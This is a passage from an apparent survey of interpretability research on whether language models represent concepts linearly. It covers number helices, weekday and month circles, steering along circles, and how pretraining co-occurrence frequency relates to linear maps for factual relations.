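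Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by changing the first number in a problem and replacing the new number's activation with one fitted for the original number. They then measured how much the score of the original answer rose. The table compares the helix with three alternatives.

| Task | Actual activation | Helix | First nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
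| $a+b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a-23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a\times1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve $x-a=0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovers most of the effect of the actual activation, and the circles without the line score 6.83. The direction for size therefore contributes little here. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. But on the last three tasks, the helix does worse than the principal components, which suggests that it misses some structure.

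### Does the model calculate on the weekday circle?

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What is six months after August?" by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by turning halfway around the month circle. The circle is present at the word "August" throughout the network. But the model combines the month with the six at the end of the prompt, in layer 18, and the answer doesn't reliably form a circle at that position until layers 22 to 25.

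Their most direct evidence comes from copying part of the layer-18 state from a month question into an unrelated addition problem. The model then output the predicted sum, such as 14, in more than 60% of cases, including answers exactly 100 too high, and it never output a month. Even when the model had answered the month question incorrectly, as with twenty months after October, copying the state produced the correct sum in 63% of cases.

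Feucht and colleagues traced the calculation to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. The neurons that matter for weekdays and months are all among these 28.

This corrects the natural reading of the 2024 intervention, at least for this model. The circle identifies the starting day or month, and a general addition mechanism computes the answer. The strong claim still fails, because that mechanism also uses circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 7 or 12.

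Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, question whether the weekday circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues had observed that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday, as if the positions between days stood for times of day. In Llama 3.1 8B, explicit clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty" produced shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while equally large changes along a direction outside the circle shifted the prediction by one to two hours.

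Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", didn't fill the gaps in the circle either. The activation moved straight from one day towards the centre, not around the circle. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. They point out that weekdays are discrete, so a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

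### Is a circle still linear?

One reply to these findings is that a circle lies in a plane, and a plane is a linear subspace. Engels and colleagues accept this in a footnote and say that their title refers only to one-dimensional features. Two linear probes, one for the cosine and one for the sine of the day's angle on the circle, are enough to recover the day, and the survey's definition of a linear representation allows this.

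Linear probes still work under this reply, but the hypothesis is weaker unless researchers limit the number of dimensions in advance. Any seven points fit into six dimensions, so "the days lie in a linear subspace" is true of every model with more than six dimensions. A fixed steering vector also no longer works, because moving two days forward from Monday requires a different vector than doing so from Friday.

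Another way to defend the strong claim is to count "is Monday", "is Tuesday" and so on as seven features. A straight line can separate any corner of a regular heptagon from the other six, so each day has its own accurate probe. Gupta and colleagues' finding of seven separate states also fits this view. But the hypothesis usually assumes that separate features have nearly orthogonal directions, and the weekday directions are far from orthogonal. Within the plane, the direction for Monday has a cosine of 0.62 with the one for Tuesday and −0.90 with the one for Thursday.

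The choice between one circle and seven directions may be a matter of degree. In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, the word vectors of a cyclic concept are made of waves, like those for dates, but each wave completes a whole number of cycles. Seven days allow three such waves, with two dimensions each. If all three were equally strong, the days would be equally far apart and no circle would stand out. If co-occurrence falls off slowly and exponentially with the interval, their formula implies that the one-cycle wave, which forms the circle, accounts for about two thirds of the variance among the days.

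### What is left to align

Weekdays have no single direction among either contexts or words, so raw alignment has to be defined differently for them. The context circle and the word circle should lie in the same plane, with the days in the same order and at the same angles.

Suppose this holds, and a context embedding of length 5 points towards Wednesday among seven word vectors of length 1. The softmax then gives Wednesday 76% of the probability, Tuesday and Thursday 12% each, and the other days almost nothing. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, observed this kind of spillover in Llama 3.1 8B. When the model answers weekday questions, most of the remaining probability goes to neighbouring days, so the output distributions also form a circle.

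They also compared distances along the circle of internal states at layer 28 with distances along the circle of output distributions. The correlation was 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. It fell to 0.89 and 0.53 when they used straight-line distances between the internal states. Steering along the curve moved probability from one day to the next, while steering in a straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbours. Gupta and colleagues found that the smooth transition depends on steering close to the output. At layer 2, moving around the circle changed the output little near each day and rapidly between days.

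These correlations show that internal states and predictions share an order, but not that they are aligned. A change of coordinates could increase the angles between the plane of the internal states and the plane of the unembedding vectors without changing any prediction. Testing alignment would require fitting one plane to the last-layer vectors of contexts where each day is the expected next word and another to the seven days' unembedding vectors, then measuring the angles between the planes with and without whitening. The weekday studies don't report these angles. Their results also don't affect the alignment claim for gender and other two-valued concepts, because a line is enough to represent two values.

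### Linear maps for common facts

Although "one day later" isn't a fixed step on the circle, it is a linear map, since the same rotation takes every day to the next. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for linear maps in factual relations, such as the one from France to Paris. They approximated the model's computation as

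$$o\approx Ws+b$$

where $s$ is a middle-layer vector for the subject (France) and $o$ is the last-layer vector from which the model predicts the object (Paris). A shared direction would be the special case in which $W$ changes nothing and $b$ is the same step for every country, so this test is easier to pass than the word-pair test.

They estimated $W$ and $b$ from eight examples per relation in GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo, whose training texts are public. To score a map, they used it to edit the subject's vector and measured how often the model's answer changed to the intended object, for example from "trumpet" to "guitar" for Miles Davis. They also counted how often each subject and object occurred together in the training text.

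| Model | Co-occurrences above which the average score exceeds 0.9 |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6B) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

In OLMo, the score had a correlation of 0.82 with the number of subject-object co-occurrences, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency alone and 0.59 for object frequency alone. The threshold was about the same throughout training, and relations that passed it early already had a good linear map. Some relations below the threshold also had one, so passing it is closer to a sufficient condition than a necessary one.

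The most interesting failure is the relation between stars and their constellations. The names co-occurred only about 21 times on average, yet OLMo-7B answered 84% of the questions correctly with a few examples in the prompt. Its linear map scored 44%, so the model must recall many of these facts in a way the map doesn't capture. This isn't a clear counterexample to the strong claim, because the constellation could still have a direction in the last layer even if the computation that produces it is nonlinear. A map estimated from eight examples could also miss a linear relation.

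The 27-concept test on LLaMA-2 used mostly common words. If the pattern in OLMo and GPT-J extends to word pairs, the test covered the cases where linear structure was most likely to appear.

However, the evidence that frequency matters is correlational. Relations that appear often, such as those between countries and cities, may also be simpler or more regular than rare ones. Karkada and colleagues ran a more direct experiment on the month circle in simple word-vector models by deleting every sentence in which two months occur together. The circle survived at moderate vector sizes because many other words also vary with the season, so geometric structure doesn't always require direct co-occurrence. Training a language model without most of the passages that mention a country together with its capital would show whether the linear map for capitals depends on them.
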